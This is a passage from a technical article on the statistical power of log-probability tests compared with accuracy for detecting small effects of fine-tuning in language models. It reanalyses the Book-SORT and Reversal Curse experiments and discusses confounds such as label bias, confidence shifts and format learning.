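The table adds the unpaired versions, in which each model answers its own set of questions.

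| | Log-odds | Greedy accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired (questions per model) | 6,560 | 10,750 |
| Paired | 280 | 2,010 |

Without pairing, log-odds needs about 39% fewer questions than accuracy to detect the same shift. That is close to the usual loss from splitting a continuous variable in two. *Checking assumptions*, an article on statistics in health research, gives an example in which splitting at the median loses as much information as discarding 36% of the data. Pairing saves far more questions with log-odds than with accuracy because subtracting the two models' scores on each question leaves only small changes in log-odds, while a flipped answer always counts as a full point.

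Comparing with a matched control takes more questions, because both copies differ from the original. If the two copies' changes are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the copies has a standard deviation of 0.42. The *t*-test then needs about 570 questions and McNemar's test about 2,800, so the ratio between them falls from 7 to 5.

These formulas rely on a normal approximation, which seems to work well enough. Kotawala calculated the required number of questions for three real pairs of models and drew repeated samples of that size. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the samples. The more common mistake is using the wrong variance in the formula. For two models with accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3 between their results, the correct number is 1,028 questions. A user who takes the figure for unpaired data from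 any of three common calculators and multiplies it by one minus the correlation gets 515.

### Where the saving comes from

The factor of 7 has a simple approximation. Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the original log-odds and σ_d that of the changes. Near zero, the normal distribution has a height of $1/(\sigma_0\sqrt{2\pi})$. The gain in accuracy is therefore about

$$\frac{\delta}{\sigma_0\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

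A question flips if its change has the right sign and is larger than its distance from zero. The average size of a normal change, ignoring its sign, is $\sigma_d\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Multiplying this by the height of the distribution gives the share of questions that flip:

$$\sigma_d\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \times \frac{1}{\sigma_0\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{\sigma_d}{\pi\sigma_0}$$

Putting both into the sample-size formula, and ignoring the tiny squared gain in the variance, McNemar's test needs

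$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{\sigma_d}{\pi\sigma_0} \times \frac{2\pi\sigma_0^2}{\delta^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{2\sigma_0\sigma_d}{\delta^2}$$

The *t*-test needs $7.85\,\sigma_d^2/\delta^2$ questions. Dividing the number needed for the accuracy test by this gives $2\sigma_0/\sigma_d$, which is twice the baseline spread divided by the spread of the changes. In the example, this ratio is 2/0.3, or 6.7, compared with 7.1 from the full calculation. The average shift δ cancels, so the ratio is about the same for any small effect.

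The ratio σ_d/σ₀ varies a lot between models. Shewale and colleagues found that under one quantization method it was 0.34 in a 0.6-billion-parameter reward model and 0.10 in an 8-billion-parameter one. If fine-tuning moved log-odds in the same proportions, accuracy would need about 6 to 20 times as many questions as log-odds on a test centred on zero. Lighter fine-tuning should generally change log-odds less and so increase this factor. The approximation fails once the changes are about as large as the original spread. When the two spreads are equal, it gives a factor of 2, while the exact factor is about 3.

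Accuracy does even worse on easy tests. Suppose the original log-odds average 1 instead of 0, for an accuracy of 84%. A uniform rise of 0.05 would add 1.2 percentage points, but if the changes also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, accuracy rises by only 0.14 points. This is because more questions lie just above zero than just below it, so random changes turn more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. McNemar's test would need more than 200,000 questions to detect the rise, while the *t*-test still needs 283. The reward models show a similar pattern. The smallest one started at 87.5% accuracy, and one method of quantization turned 133 of its correct preferences wrong and 71 of its incorrect ones right. Shewale and colleagues attribute such imbalances to the larger number of originally correct preferences, since any one incorrect preference was more likely to flip than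 a correct one.

Continuous scores also tend to separate models better. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared benchmarks by their signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the differences between models' scores are large relative to the random variation. Replacing the usual metric with bits per byte on the correct answer raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. These figures come from separately trained models scored by raw log-probability, so they don't carry over directly to the log-odds of two fine-tuned copies of the same model.

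### When accuracy needs fewer questions

The worked example assumes that the effect is spread over all questions. Suppose instead that fine-tuning adds 0.25 to the log-odds of the 20% of questions whose log-odds are closest to zero and nothing to the rest, with the same random changes as before. This could happen if a small amount of new knowledge helps only where the model was undecided. The average shift is still 0.05, but accuracy now rises by more than five percentage points. McNemar's test needs about 260 questions and the *t*-test about 310. The *t*-test averages over all questions, and 80% of them changed only at random.

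Extreme values are probably a more common problem. A few very large changes can inflate the standard deviation in the *t*-test, while McNemar's test counts each flip once, whatever the size of the change. Suppose that the change has a standard deviation of 8 nats instead of 0.3 on one question in a hundred, with the same average of 0.05. The table shows how many questions each test needs, rounded to the nearest ten.

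| Test | No extreme changes | 1% extreme changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *t*-test on log-odds | 280 | 2,290 |
| *t*-test with each change capped at ±1 nat | 280 | 310 |
| Sign test | 450 | 450 |
| McNemar's test | 2,010 | 2,130 |

The sign test counts how many log-odds rose and how many fell. Like McNemar's test, it ignores the size of the changes, but it uses every question instead of only those whose log-odds crossed zero. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test is a compromise between the sign test and the *t*-test. It ranks the changes by size, which limits the effect of very large ones. When the changes are normally distributed, it needs only about 5% more questions than the *t*-test.

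Extreme log-probabilities can reverse the sign of an average effect. In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text*, Ranard (2026) had models forecast the rest of an equation in 1,363 passages from physics and mathematics papers. A separate model then computed the log-probability of the real ending, once with the forecast in its prompt and once with the same amount of preceding text from the paper. Forecasts from GPT-5.4 nano on its lowest reasoning setting appeared to make the real ending less probable, by 0.089 nats per token. When Ranard counted every token's log-probability below −2 as −2, the same forecasts made it more probable, by 0.080 nats per token. A partly correct forecast made the scoring model confident about the next token, so where the real equation differed from the forecast, a single token could lower the total log-probability by more than the forecast had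 raised it elsewhere. The ranking of the stronger models stayed the same under several ways of reducing the influence of extreme values.

However, capping and ranking estimate the typical change rather than the average one, which can make an effect harder to detect when it comes from large changes on a few questions. If training on a novel teaches the model the answers to 1% of the questions, raising their log-odds by 5, and has no systematic effect on the others, the average shift is again 0.05. The ordinary *t*-test needs about 1,060 questions to detect this shift, but the version capped at ±1 needs about 7,800 because the cap removes most of the effect.

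A histogram of the changes usually shows which case applies, and the questions with the largest changes are worth reading individually. A permutation test keeps the plain average without assuming that the changes are normally distributed. It repeatedly swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. Kübler and colleagues recommend this test for any score that isn't simply right or wrong. It gives a more trustworthy p-value when the data contain extreme values, but it doesn't restore the statistical power lost because of them.

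## Two fine-tuning experiments that used log-probabilities

Two published experiments, Book-SORT and the Reversal Curse experiment, used log-probabilities after accuracy had shown no effect of fine-tuning. In the Reversal Curse experiment, accuracy was close to zero, and log-probabilities showed no shift towards the right answer.

### Book-SORT

Pink and colleagues built Book-SORT to test for episodic memory, the memory of events and of when and where they happened. They adapted the task from psychology experiments in which people judge the order of two things they have seen. Book-SORT has about 36,000 pairs of passages, each 20 or 50 words long, from nine books that had recently entered the US public domain, so existing models had probably not trained on them.

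Without access to the books, Llama3-8b-Instruct ordered 51% to 52% of the pairs correctly, and Mistral-7b-v0.2-Instruct 51%. With an excerpt containing both passages in the prompt, they ordered 93% and 85% correctly, so both models could follow the instructions. People can do the task from memory. An average of about a week after finishing *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd*, 155 readers were 64% accurate on 50-word passages and 56% accurate on 20-word ones.

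To give the models a comparable memory, Pink and colleagues fine-tuned both on the nine books. They divided the books into 116 chunks of 5,000 words, each presented with its book's title, and added 3,500 unrelated examples of instructions and replies to preserve the models' ability to follow instructions. One epoch, or pass through this material, took only 19 steps of gradient descent, and training ran for up to five epochs. The matched control trained on the 3,500 instruction examples alone. Another comparison model trained on summaries of the books instead of the full text.

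The models did learn something from the books. Models trained on them had substantially lower perplexity on the test passages than the instruction-only controls. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means that the model predicts the text better.

McNemar's test, however, found no significant difference in accuracy on the ordering task between the book-trained model and its control at any epoch, for either Llama or Mistral, even without correcting for multiple comparisons.

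The researchers then ran a paired *t*-test on the log-ratio score to look for a sub-threshold shift. The fine-tuned models generally scored higher than the original. After one epoch, the book-trained model also scored higher than the other fine-tuned models (p < 0.01), but Pink and colleagues describe the difference as very small.

A test with this many questions can detect a very small effect. Suppose it used all 36,000 pairs, and the difference in log-odds between the two models varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, as in the earlier power calculation. An average difference of about 0.004 nats, which moves the correct answer's share from 50.0% to 50.1%, would then be enough for p below 0.01. Under the other assumptions of that calculation, accuracy would have to rise by about 0.45 percentage points for McNemar's test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.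 The real spread may be different, but with this many questions it is unsurprising that a *t*-test detects a difference too small to detect from accuracy.

The p-value deserves some caution because two models and five epochs allow ten comparisons between a book-trained model and its control, and Pink and colleagues describe no correction for multiple comparisons in the *t*-test. If the books had no effect, ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.01 about 10% of the time.

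The higher score also has another possible explanation. The book-trained model had trained on 5,000-word samples, while the control had seen only the instruction samples, and practice with longer texts could itself have raised the score. The chunks also came in the same kind of prompt that the researchers use to present excerpts, including the book's title. A control trained on 116 chunks of other books would have matched the book-trained model in both text length and prompt format.

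Fine-tuning also made Llama slightly worse at the task itself. With excerpts in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 93% to 90% after one epoch and to 88% after three. The control's accuracy fell to 91% after one epoch. This loss of skill could hide a small gain from memory.

Pink and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on the books brought no substantial improvement, which fits all of these results. They also concluded that the weights of current transformers (the type of network behind these models) support memory for facts but not episodic memory. Results from two models and at most 95 training steps are weak evidence for this second conclusion, especially since the training gave the models little information about order. Passages in Book-SORT can be up to 16,000 words apart, and any two more than 5,000 words apart come from different chunks. Only chapter headings and the plot indicate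 a chunk's place in the book.

### Later work on memory for order

A follow-up, *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2026), put an entire novel in the prompt instead of fine-tuning on it. The researchers gave two Llama 3.1 models *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and asked about the order of the passages in 296 pairs. Like human readers, the models did better when the passages were further apart, reaching at least 70% accuracy on the most distant pairs. They did about as well when the researchers shuffled the novel in blocks of four sentences, so they weren't relying mainly on the plot.

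The models relied on a signal for position in the text. One attention head (a component that retrieves information from earlier in the prompt) recovered this signal when the passages reappeared in the question. Removing the signal from the head's output cut performance by 10% to 15%, to near chance. The researchers also showed the model each pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities, so a preference for the letter A or B could not affect the result. The experiment did not involve fine-tuning, but it suggests one reason Book-SORT's fine-tuned models struggled. The position signal forms while the model processes the novel in its prompt, which doesn't change its weights.

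A model's weights can also record the order in which it learned facts. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts in sequence. A simple classifier using the model's internal activations could then distinguish facts in the first set from facts in the last with about 90% accuracy. After further fine-tuning, the model itself could name a fact's training stage about 80% of the time. When the researchers mixed all six sets together from the start, the classifier did no better than chance. The order of learning matches the order of a book only if the model trains on the book from beginning to end. Still, the result shows that a model can contain information that ordinary questions don't bring out.

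### The Reversal Curse test

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". They fine-tuned GPT-3 models on facts about fictitious celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". For 30 of the facts, the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. A third set of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to help the models learn that such facts are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases for each order in which it appeared.

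When a question followed the training order, the largest model gave the exact answer for 50.0% of the name-first facts and 96.7% of the description-first facts. When the question reversed that order, the model gave the exact answer for 0.0% and 0.1%, respectively.

Accuracy can stay at zero even when the probability of the correct answer rises substantially. In most runs, the correct name had an average log-probability of about −10.5 nats after its description, or a probability of about 1 in 36,000. A 150-fold increase would raise this to only 0.4%, and the model would still almost never produce the name.

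The researchers therefore compared the correct name's log-probability with that of a random wrong name. For each of the 30 name-first facts, they chose a wrong name at random from the fine-tuning data, wrote the description into 10 prompts that were not in the training data, and averaged each name's log-probability over those prompts. They ran a paired *t*-test on the 30 pairs of averages and, as a second check, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions instead of averages.

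The random name is necessary because fine-tuning on a list of names tends to make all of them more probable. The probability of a wrong name from the same data should rise equally, so any remaining difference should come from a link between the correct name and its description.

Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on 12 fine-tuned models, with three random seeds for each of four model sizes. Neither test found a significant difference for any model. The last column of the table shows the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and p-values.

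| GPT-3 size | Correct minus random name in three runs (nats) | Lowest *t*-test p-value | Highest upper limit in any run (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 350 million | −0.15, −0.43, −0.97 | 0.15 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99, −0.28, −0.45 | 0.11 | 0.9 |
| 6.7 billion | −0.80, −0.56, −0.94 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 175 billion | −0.19, −0.70, +0.28 | 0.62 | 2.5 |

### What 30 facts could rule out

The p-values and average differences also show how much the differences varied between facts. If the test was paired, as the paper states, the standard deviation of the differences was between 2.7 and 3.7 nats in 10 of the 12 models, and higher in the other two. With 30 pairs, a *t*-test detects an average difference of half a standard deviation about 75% of the time, and smaller differences less often.

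If the standard deviation is 3 nats, half a standard deviation is 1.5 nats, which would make the correct name about 4.5 times as probable as a random one. If training had only doubled its relative probability, the test would have detected the effect in fewer than a quarter of such experiments. Detecting a difference of 0.1 nats with 80% power would have required about 7,100 facts.

The results narrow this down somewhat, because most of the differences were negative. In the nine models below 175 billion parameters, the confidence intervals rule out the correct name being more than about 2.5 times as probable as a random one. For the largest model, they allow a factor of up to about 4 in two runs and 12 in the third. Berglund and colleagues write that the correct name's likelihood "will not be higher than for a random name". Their data support the weaker claim that any increase was too small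 to detect with 30 facts.

The spread is so large because the test compares two different names, and some names are longer or more unusual than others. Scoring all 30 names after all 30 descriptions would make it possible to remove much of this variation, by subtracting each name's average score after the other 29 descriptions from its score after its own. A similar subtraction would remove differences between descriptions. The test could then detect a smaller effect with the same 30 facts.

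### Choosing the random answer

Random wrong answers are a fair baseline only if the model has been trained to produce them in the same way as the correct answer. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the reversal experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the likelihood of the correct name with those of three random wrong names, so chance accuracy was 25%. The original model scored near that level, but its accuracy fell almost to zero after fine-tuning because it had learned to assign higher likelihood to names that had followed a description in training, whichever description was in the question.

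This could also have affected the original test. Berglund and colleagues drew their random names from the fine-tuning data, which included names that had followed descriptions. A few of these among the 30 would have made the random names score higher, which might explain why the correct name scored lower in 11 of the 12 models. Those 11 results are not independent evidence, since all the models learned the same facts.

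In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught models invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing" (a fictitious city). They then asked where Russ's spouse was born, without letting the models write out any reasoning. For two open-weight models, they compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers randomly reassigned to other questions. This comparison controls for cities that a model finds probable whatever the question, because they lower both average losses equally. The two losses stayed nearly identical throughout training, and accuracy stayed at chance.

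In other versions of that experiment, models could combine an invented fact with a real one from pretraining, or two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document. The near-identical losses were therefore good evidence about one way of training, but they did not show that language models can't combine facts silently.

### Comparing the two experiments

| | Book-SORT | Reversal Curse |
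| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | Log-ratio of the correct letter | Raw log-probability of the correct name |
| Compared with | The same answer in a matched control | A random name in the same model |
| Number of pairs | Up to about 36,000 | 30 |
| Accuracy after training | Close to chance, with no difference from the control | Close to zero on reversed questions |
| Log-probability result | A very small advantage after one epoch (p < 0.01) | No significant difference in 12 models |

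The outcomes may differ more because of the experiments' designs than because of what the models learned. With the spreads assumed above, Book-SORT could detect a shift several hundred times smaller than the reversal test could. If training on "A is B" had produced a benefit as small as the one in Book-SORT, the reversal test would almost certainly have missed it.

The reversal test, however, had a more closely matched baseline in one respect. It compared the log-probabilities that the same model gave to correct and random names, so practice with longer texts, or any other general effect of training, would have affected both. Book-SORT compared two models whose training differed in more than the content of the books, so its result is more convincing as evidence that the models differed than as evidence that one of them remembered the books.

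### What later work found about reversals

Multiple-choice questions can reveal knowledge that free recall misses. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six open-weight chat models on the same kind of name-first facts. The models were right at most 4% of the time when asked to name the person who fitted a description, but 65% to 78% of the time when given four names to choose from.

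This is probably not reversed recall, though, because a model that sees the names can recall each person's description in the order it learned and look for a match. When the researchers told four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, 82% to 97% of those facts began with a name. The results for facts learned with the description first also support this explanation. The models answered 84% to 94% of open questions about these facts correctly, but only 22% to 31% when they had to choose from four names. Berglund and colleagues' log-probability test didn't list any names, so it measured something closer to free recall, and Lin and colleagues' results don't contradict it.

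Lampinen and colleagues found some generalisation when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. They fine-tuned Gemini on related facts about animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. The model did better than chance on reversed statements, perhaps because other facts in the training data pointed to the same answer. The model reversed the original celebrity facts almost perfectly when they were in its prompt instead of its training data. Scores were similarly high when the fine-tuning data also included inferences that a model had drawn from facts in its prompt.

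Small changes to training can also help. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. A one-billion-parameter model then succeeded on 50% of reversal tasks, up from almost none.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what has to change in training for models to reverse facts. Standard next-token training still gave almost no correct reversals, even though the models saw many other facts in both directions. Hiding parts of each sentence and training the model to fill them in raised accuracy on the celebrity facts to 45% for Gemma-3 4B and 86% for BERT-Large, an older type of model that can use the words on both sides of a gap. If the researchers never hid the name, accuracy fell to zero. This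 fits Berglund and colleagues' tentative explanation that training on "A is B" teaches a model to predict B from A and gives it no reason to learn the reverse.

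## What can raise the score without new knowledge

In Book-SORT, the fine-tuned models generally had higher log-ratio scores than the original, but some of them had never been trained on the books, so knowledge of the books can't explain the gains in those models. Fine-tuning can raise the score in several other ways, and most leave traces that a researcher can look for.

### Lower confidence

Take a model that guesses on a test with two allowed answers. On every question it prefers one answer by *d* nats, and it is right half the time. The log-odds of the correct answer are therefore +*d* on half the questions and −*d* on the other half, and the mean log-ratio score is

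$$\bar r = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(1+e^{-d})+\log(1+e^{d})\right]$$

The product of the two terms in round brackets is $2+e^{d}+e^{-d}$, which is the square of $e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}$. Since $e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}$ equals $2\cosh(d/2)$,

$$\bar r = -\log\left(2\cosh\tfrac{d}{2}\right)$$

| *d* | Correct answer's share when right and when wrong | Mean log-ratio score | Mean log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
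| 2 | 0.88, 0.12 | −1.13 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73, 0.27 | −0.81 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.62, 0.38 | −0.72 | 0 |

Cutting *d* from 2 to 1 raises the score by 0.31 nats, although the model has learned nothing and its accuracy is still 50%. Because the score is logarithmic, a confident wrong guess lowers it more than a confident right guess raises it, so a guessing model scores best when it gives the answers equal probability.

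The same algebra works for any question with two allowed answers:

$$r = \frac{l}{2} - \log\left(2\cosh\tfrac{l}{2}\right)$$

The first term depends on which answer the model favours, and the second only on how strongly it favours its preferred answer. An average of log-ratio scores can therefore rise because the log-odds moved towards the correct answers or because they shrank towards zero, whereas an average of log-odds contains only the first term.

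Researchers often describe confidence by a temperature, a number that divides all the logits. A temperature of 2 halves every log-odds, and so halves their mean. Lowering confidence this way can raise the mean only if it started below zero, and then only as far as zero.

Another check is to fit a temperature to each model on half the questions and compare the models on the other half. With its sign reversed, the mean log-ratio score is the log loss over the allowed answers. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) splits such losses into calibration error, which the best possible rescaling of the predictions would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. It estimates the refinement error as the lowest loss that any temperature gives. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) points out that this rescaling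 can't change the refinement error when there are two answers. Any improvement it brings in that case comes from calibration alone.

This second check is weak when a model is close to guessing. In the earlier power calculation, the log-odds had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Raising them all by 0.05 increases the mean log-ratio score by about 0.025 nats, but by only about 0.001 nats if each model is scored at its best temperature, because the best temperature for a model close to guessing makes its answer probabilities almost equal. The mean log-odds are therefore the better statistic on a test like Book-SORT.

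Many models are overconfident enough for this to matter. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) divided the logits of Gemma 3 12B by 3.3 to make the model's confidence match its accuracy on a large set of two-option questions. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) reports a corresponding divisor of about 10.5 for Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 57.3% of 600 multiple-choice questions correctly with an average confidence of 96.3%.

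Sumit and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for five rounds on its own answers to 3,000 trivia questions. They corrected the model's overconfidence before training, then applied the same correction afterward to measure how far its confidence had drifted from its accuracy. The standard recipe left the model overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Replacing half of its answers with reference answers from the datasets left it underconfident by 19.0 points. Accuracy was about 57% with both recipes, and the model's ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones barely changed. They measured calibration, not the log-ratio score, but without the correction the second recipe would almost certainly have raised that score.

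Fine-tuning on correct answers to a related task can also reduce confidence. Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on Arabic reading comprehension and tested them in six other languages, with 100 four-option questions in each. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, and with four options it can't exceed 2 bits. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy rose by 0.42 bits on average, and the mean probability of the correct answer fell by 0.01. In Amharic, entropy rose by 1.05 bits and the correct answer's probability rose by only 0.01.

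The mean log-ratio score can rise a lot while the correct answer's mean share of the probability stays the same. Suppose the correct answer's share is 0.97 on 40% of questions and 0.01 on the rest, and fine-tuning changes these shares to 0.70 and 0.19. The mean share stays at 0.394, but the mean log-ratio score rises from −2.78 to −1.14. A researcher who saw only the log-ratio scores might conclude that the model had learned a lot.

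### Weaker label bias

Label bias works the same way. Suppose a model adds *b* nats to the log-odds of A over B whatever the two options say, and the content of the question adds *s* nats in favour of the correct answer. The log-odds of the correct answer are then *s* + *b* when A is correct and *s* − *b* when B is. For a guessing model *s* is 0, so if A and B are correct equally often, this is the earlier case with *b* in place of *d*. Halving *b* therefore raises the mean log-ratio score, as halving *d* did.

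The mean log-odds equal *s* before and after because the correct letters are balanced, so the bias cancels. If A were correct on 55% of questions, a bias of 1 nat towards A would add 0.1 to the mean log-odds, twice the effect in the power calculation.

Accuracy can hide such a bias. The question-answering system in *PageRecall* (2026) answered 84% of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, but it chose the last option, D, 22 times, although the correct letters were probably spread almost evenly. The options appeared in only one order, so nobody could tell whether the system preferred the letter D or the last position.

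Fine-tuning can increase or reduce label bias. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, found that an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a model, raised the logit of the letter D by about 1.1 whatever the options contained. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (2025) trained adapters to reduce such biases without using labelled answers, so the models could not learn which answers were correct.

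With more than two options, the log-odds give less protection against changes in a model's bias towards particular letters. Suppose a model guesses among four options with a bias of 1.1 nats towards D, and each letter is correct a quarter of the time. Removing the bias raises the mean log-ratio score from −1.52 to −1.39 and the mean log-odds from −1.21 to −1.10. A safer statistic is the log-probability of the correct answer minus the average log-probability of all the allowed answers. For this model its mean is zero with or without the bias, and for two options it equals half the log-odds.

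Showing each question with the options in different positions also helps, provided the log-probabilities are combined before the score is calculated. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) rotated four options through all four positions and added up the log-probabilities that each option received. A constant preference for a letter adds the same amount to every option's total, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Averaging the log-ratio scores from the separate rotations would not remove the preference's effect, because each score already includes the penalty for a misplaced preference.

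Testing with only one order of the answer options can overstate or understate a gain. Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned three models that answer questions about images. Averaged over both orders, their accuracy on an independent set of spatial questions rose by 3.2 points for LLaVA-1.5, 23.1 for LLaVA-NeXT and 6.0 for Idefics2. In the benchmark's own order, the gain for LLaVA-1.5 looked twice as large and the gain for Idefics2 seemed absent, because the models preferred different answers when they were unsure.

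### Whether this could explain Book-SORT's result

Pink and colleagues balanced the correct letters in Book-SORT, which protects accuracy and the mean log-odds from label bias, but not the mean log-ratio score. They also chose a prompt for each model partly because it produced A and B about equally often. However, they chose these prompts before fine-tuning and with book excerpts included, so the fine-tuned models could still have been biased toward one letter when tested without an excerpt.

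A 1% difference in confidence could produce a result like the published one. Suppose that the control guessed with log-odds of +1 and −1, from overconfidence or label bias, and that the book-trained model guessed with +0.99 and −0.99. The book-trained model's mean log-ratio score would be 0.0023 nats higher. If the difference in log-odds between the models also varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, as in the earlier calculation, a *t*-test on 36,000 pairs would typically give a p-value of about 0.008. If training on the books instead made the model slightly more confident, the change in confidence could hide a real memory of them.

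The difference in mean log-odds between the book-trained model and its control, with its standard error, would settle this point. A difference clearly above zero would mean that training moved probability towards the correct order. A difference close to zero, with a small standard error, would make lower confidence or weaker label bias the better explanation. Computing the difference requires only the saved probabilities of A and B.

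### Learning the format

A model can learn to connect an answer it already knows to the right label, which raises the correct letter's share and therefore the log-ratio score. Learning to reply with a letter doesn't raise the score by itself.

Haj Ahmed and colleagues found what looks like a large effect of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They compared only the probabilities of the digits 1 to 4, so a general rise in the probability of writing a digit couldn't have raised the score. After the Arabic training, the mean probability of the correct answer rose by 0.29, and accuracy went from 45.3% to 78.8%. Hebrew, Maltese and Amharic, which are related to Arabic, gained 22 to 44 points, while French, Japanese and Korean gained 29 to 33. After adjusting for each model's starting accuracy, the related languages gained less than the unrelated ones.

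Letting the original model write out its reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 41.0 points without any training. The researchers concluded that the model could already understand the passages and that training had mainly taught it to answer in the required form. The results in unrelated languages wouldn't establish this on their own, because training on Arabic could also improve reading comprehension in general. The gain from reasoning makes that less likely because it shows the model already had most of the necessary ability.

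Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared 12 prompt templates on several sets of questions and found that the template typically influenced the logits more than the question did. Fine-tuning can therefore shift the scores on every question at once if it changes how the model responds to the template.

Training on ordinary prose can make a model stop answering in the expected format. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, one model's total probability on the four answer letters fell from 0.857 to 0.123 after further training on chemistry texts, and its most probable replies became the openings of prose sentences. If the letters' relative probabilities had stayed the same, the raw log-probability of the correct letter would have fallen by about 1.9 nats. A researcher using the raw score could mistake this drop for lost knowledge, or miss a real gain in knowledge because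 of it.

*How2Everything* (2026), a benchmark of how-to instructions, checked in two ways whether gains came from learning the format. It applied the same training to versions of a model from earlier in pretraining, and it trained on some topics and tested on others. If a gain comes mainly from the format, the earlier, weaker versions should gain almost as much as the stronger ones, and the gain should carry over to topics that weren't in the training data.

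### Text length, topic and familiar answers

Practice with fiction could have raised the score, as could practice with longer texts, which Pink and colleagues suggested. Before any fine-tuning, models did better than chance on passages that were very close together or very far apart in a book, which suggests that common sense about stories helps with some pairs. Training on any novels might improve that common sense. This would raise both the mean log-odds and the log-ratio score, so no choice of score can distinguish the improvement from memory of these particular books.

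Exposure to the answer itself can also raise the score without new knowledge. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, and measured how much more probable a keyword from the text became after unrelated prompts. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water could be vermilion. Three presentations of a text were enough to produce the effect. It occurred mostly when the keyword had been surprising in its text, with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 before training, and it was much weaker after prompts on a different theme.

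If the training text mentioned "vermilion", the correct option on a test question, but none of the colours used as wrong options, fine-tuning would raise the score whether or not the model had learned the relevant fact. The wrong options therefore need the same exposure as the correct one, as in the Reversal Curse test. Chodavarapu instead tested words for spatial relations that had appeared in training only as wrong options. LLaVA-NeXT still showed about two-thirds of its gain on these words, so a tendency to choose previously correct words can't explain most of the gain.

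Exposure should matter less when the answers are the letters A and B. English prose uses the word "A" often and "B" rarely, so training on novels could conceivably strengthen a model's preference for A. But this would cancel in the mean log-odds if each letter is correct equally often.

### A design that separates the causes

No single comparison rules out all of these explanations. The table lists the main comparisons a researcher can use to test whether a model learned something from a particular text.

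| Comparison | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matched control trained on other texts of the same length, type and format | Extra training, text length, format, practice with the genre | Chance differences between two training runs, and exposure to names and phrases |
| Placebo questions, which the text does not bear on | A general improvement at the task | Effects limited to the text's topic |
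| Shuffled text | Exposure to the words alone | Effects that need readable sentences, such as practice with prose |
| Counterfactual text, with the facts exchanged | Topic, style and exposure to the answers | Whether the model can use what it learned elsewhere |
| Swapped labels, if the training data contain questions and answers | Format learning | Knowledge in the questions themselves |
| Random answers scored as if they were correct | Lower confidence, and a shared rise in all the answers | Which part of the training caused the remaining gain |

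The original model is a poor substitute for a matched control. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) trained a model to rate text with explanations attached. The untrained model did worst, behind even the model trained with random dictionary words in place of the explanations. Training on the real explanations with their words shuffled worked better than training on unrelated words, so some of the benefit came from vocabulary alone. The control also needs to train for the same number of epochs. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) found that the usefulness of a model's confidence scores could change considerably from one epoch to the next.

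Chodavarapu trained the controls on questions about attributes, counts and parts, but not about spatial relations. On the independent spatial questions, LLaVA-NeXT scored 62.8% before training, 66.1% after control training and 87.1% after training on spatial questions alone, so most of its gain depended on the spatial material. The corresponding scores for Idefics2 were 63.8%, 66.1% and 68.7%, so training on other kinds of questions produced almost half of its gain.

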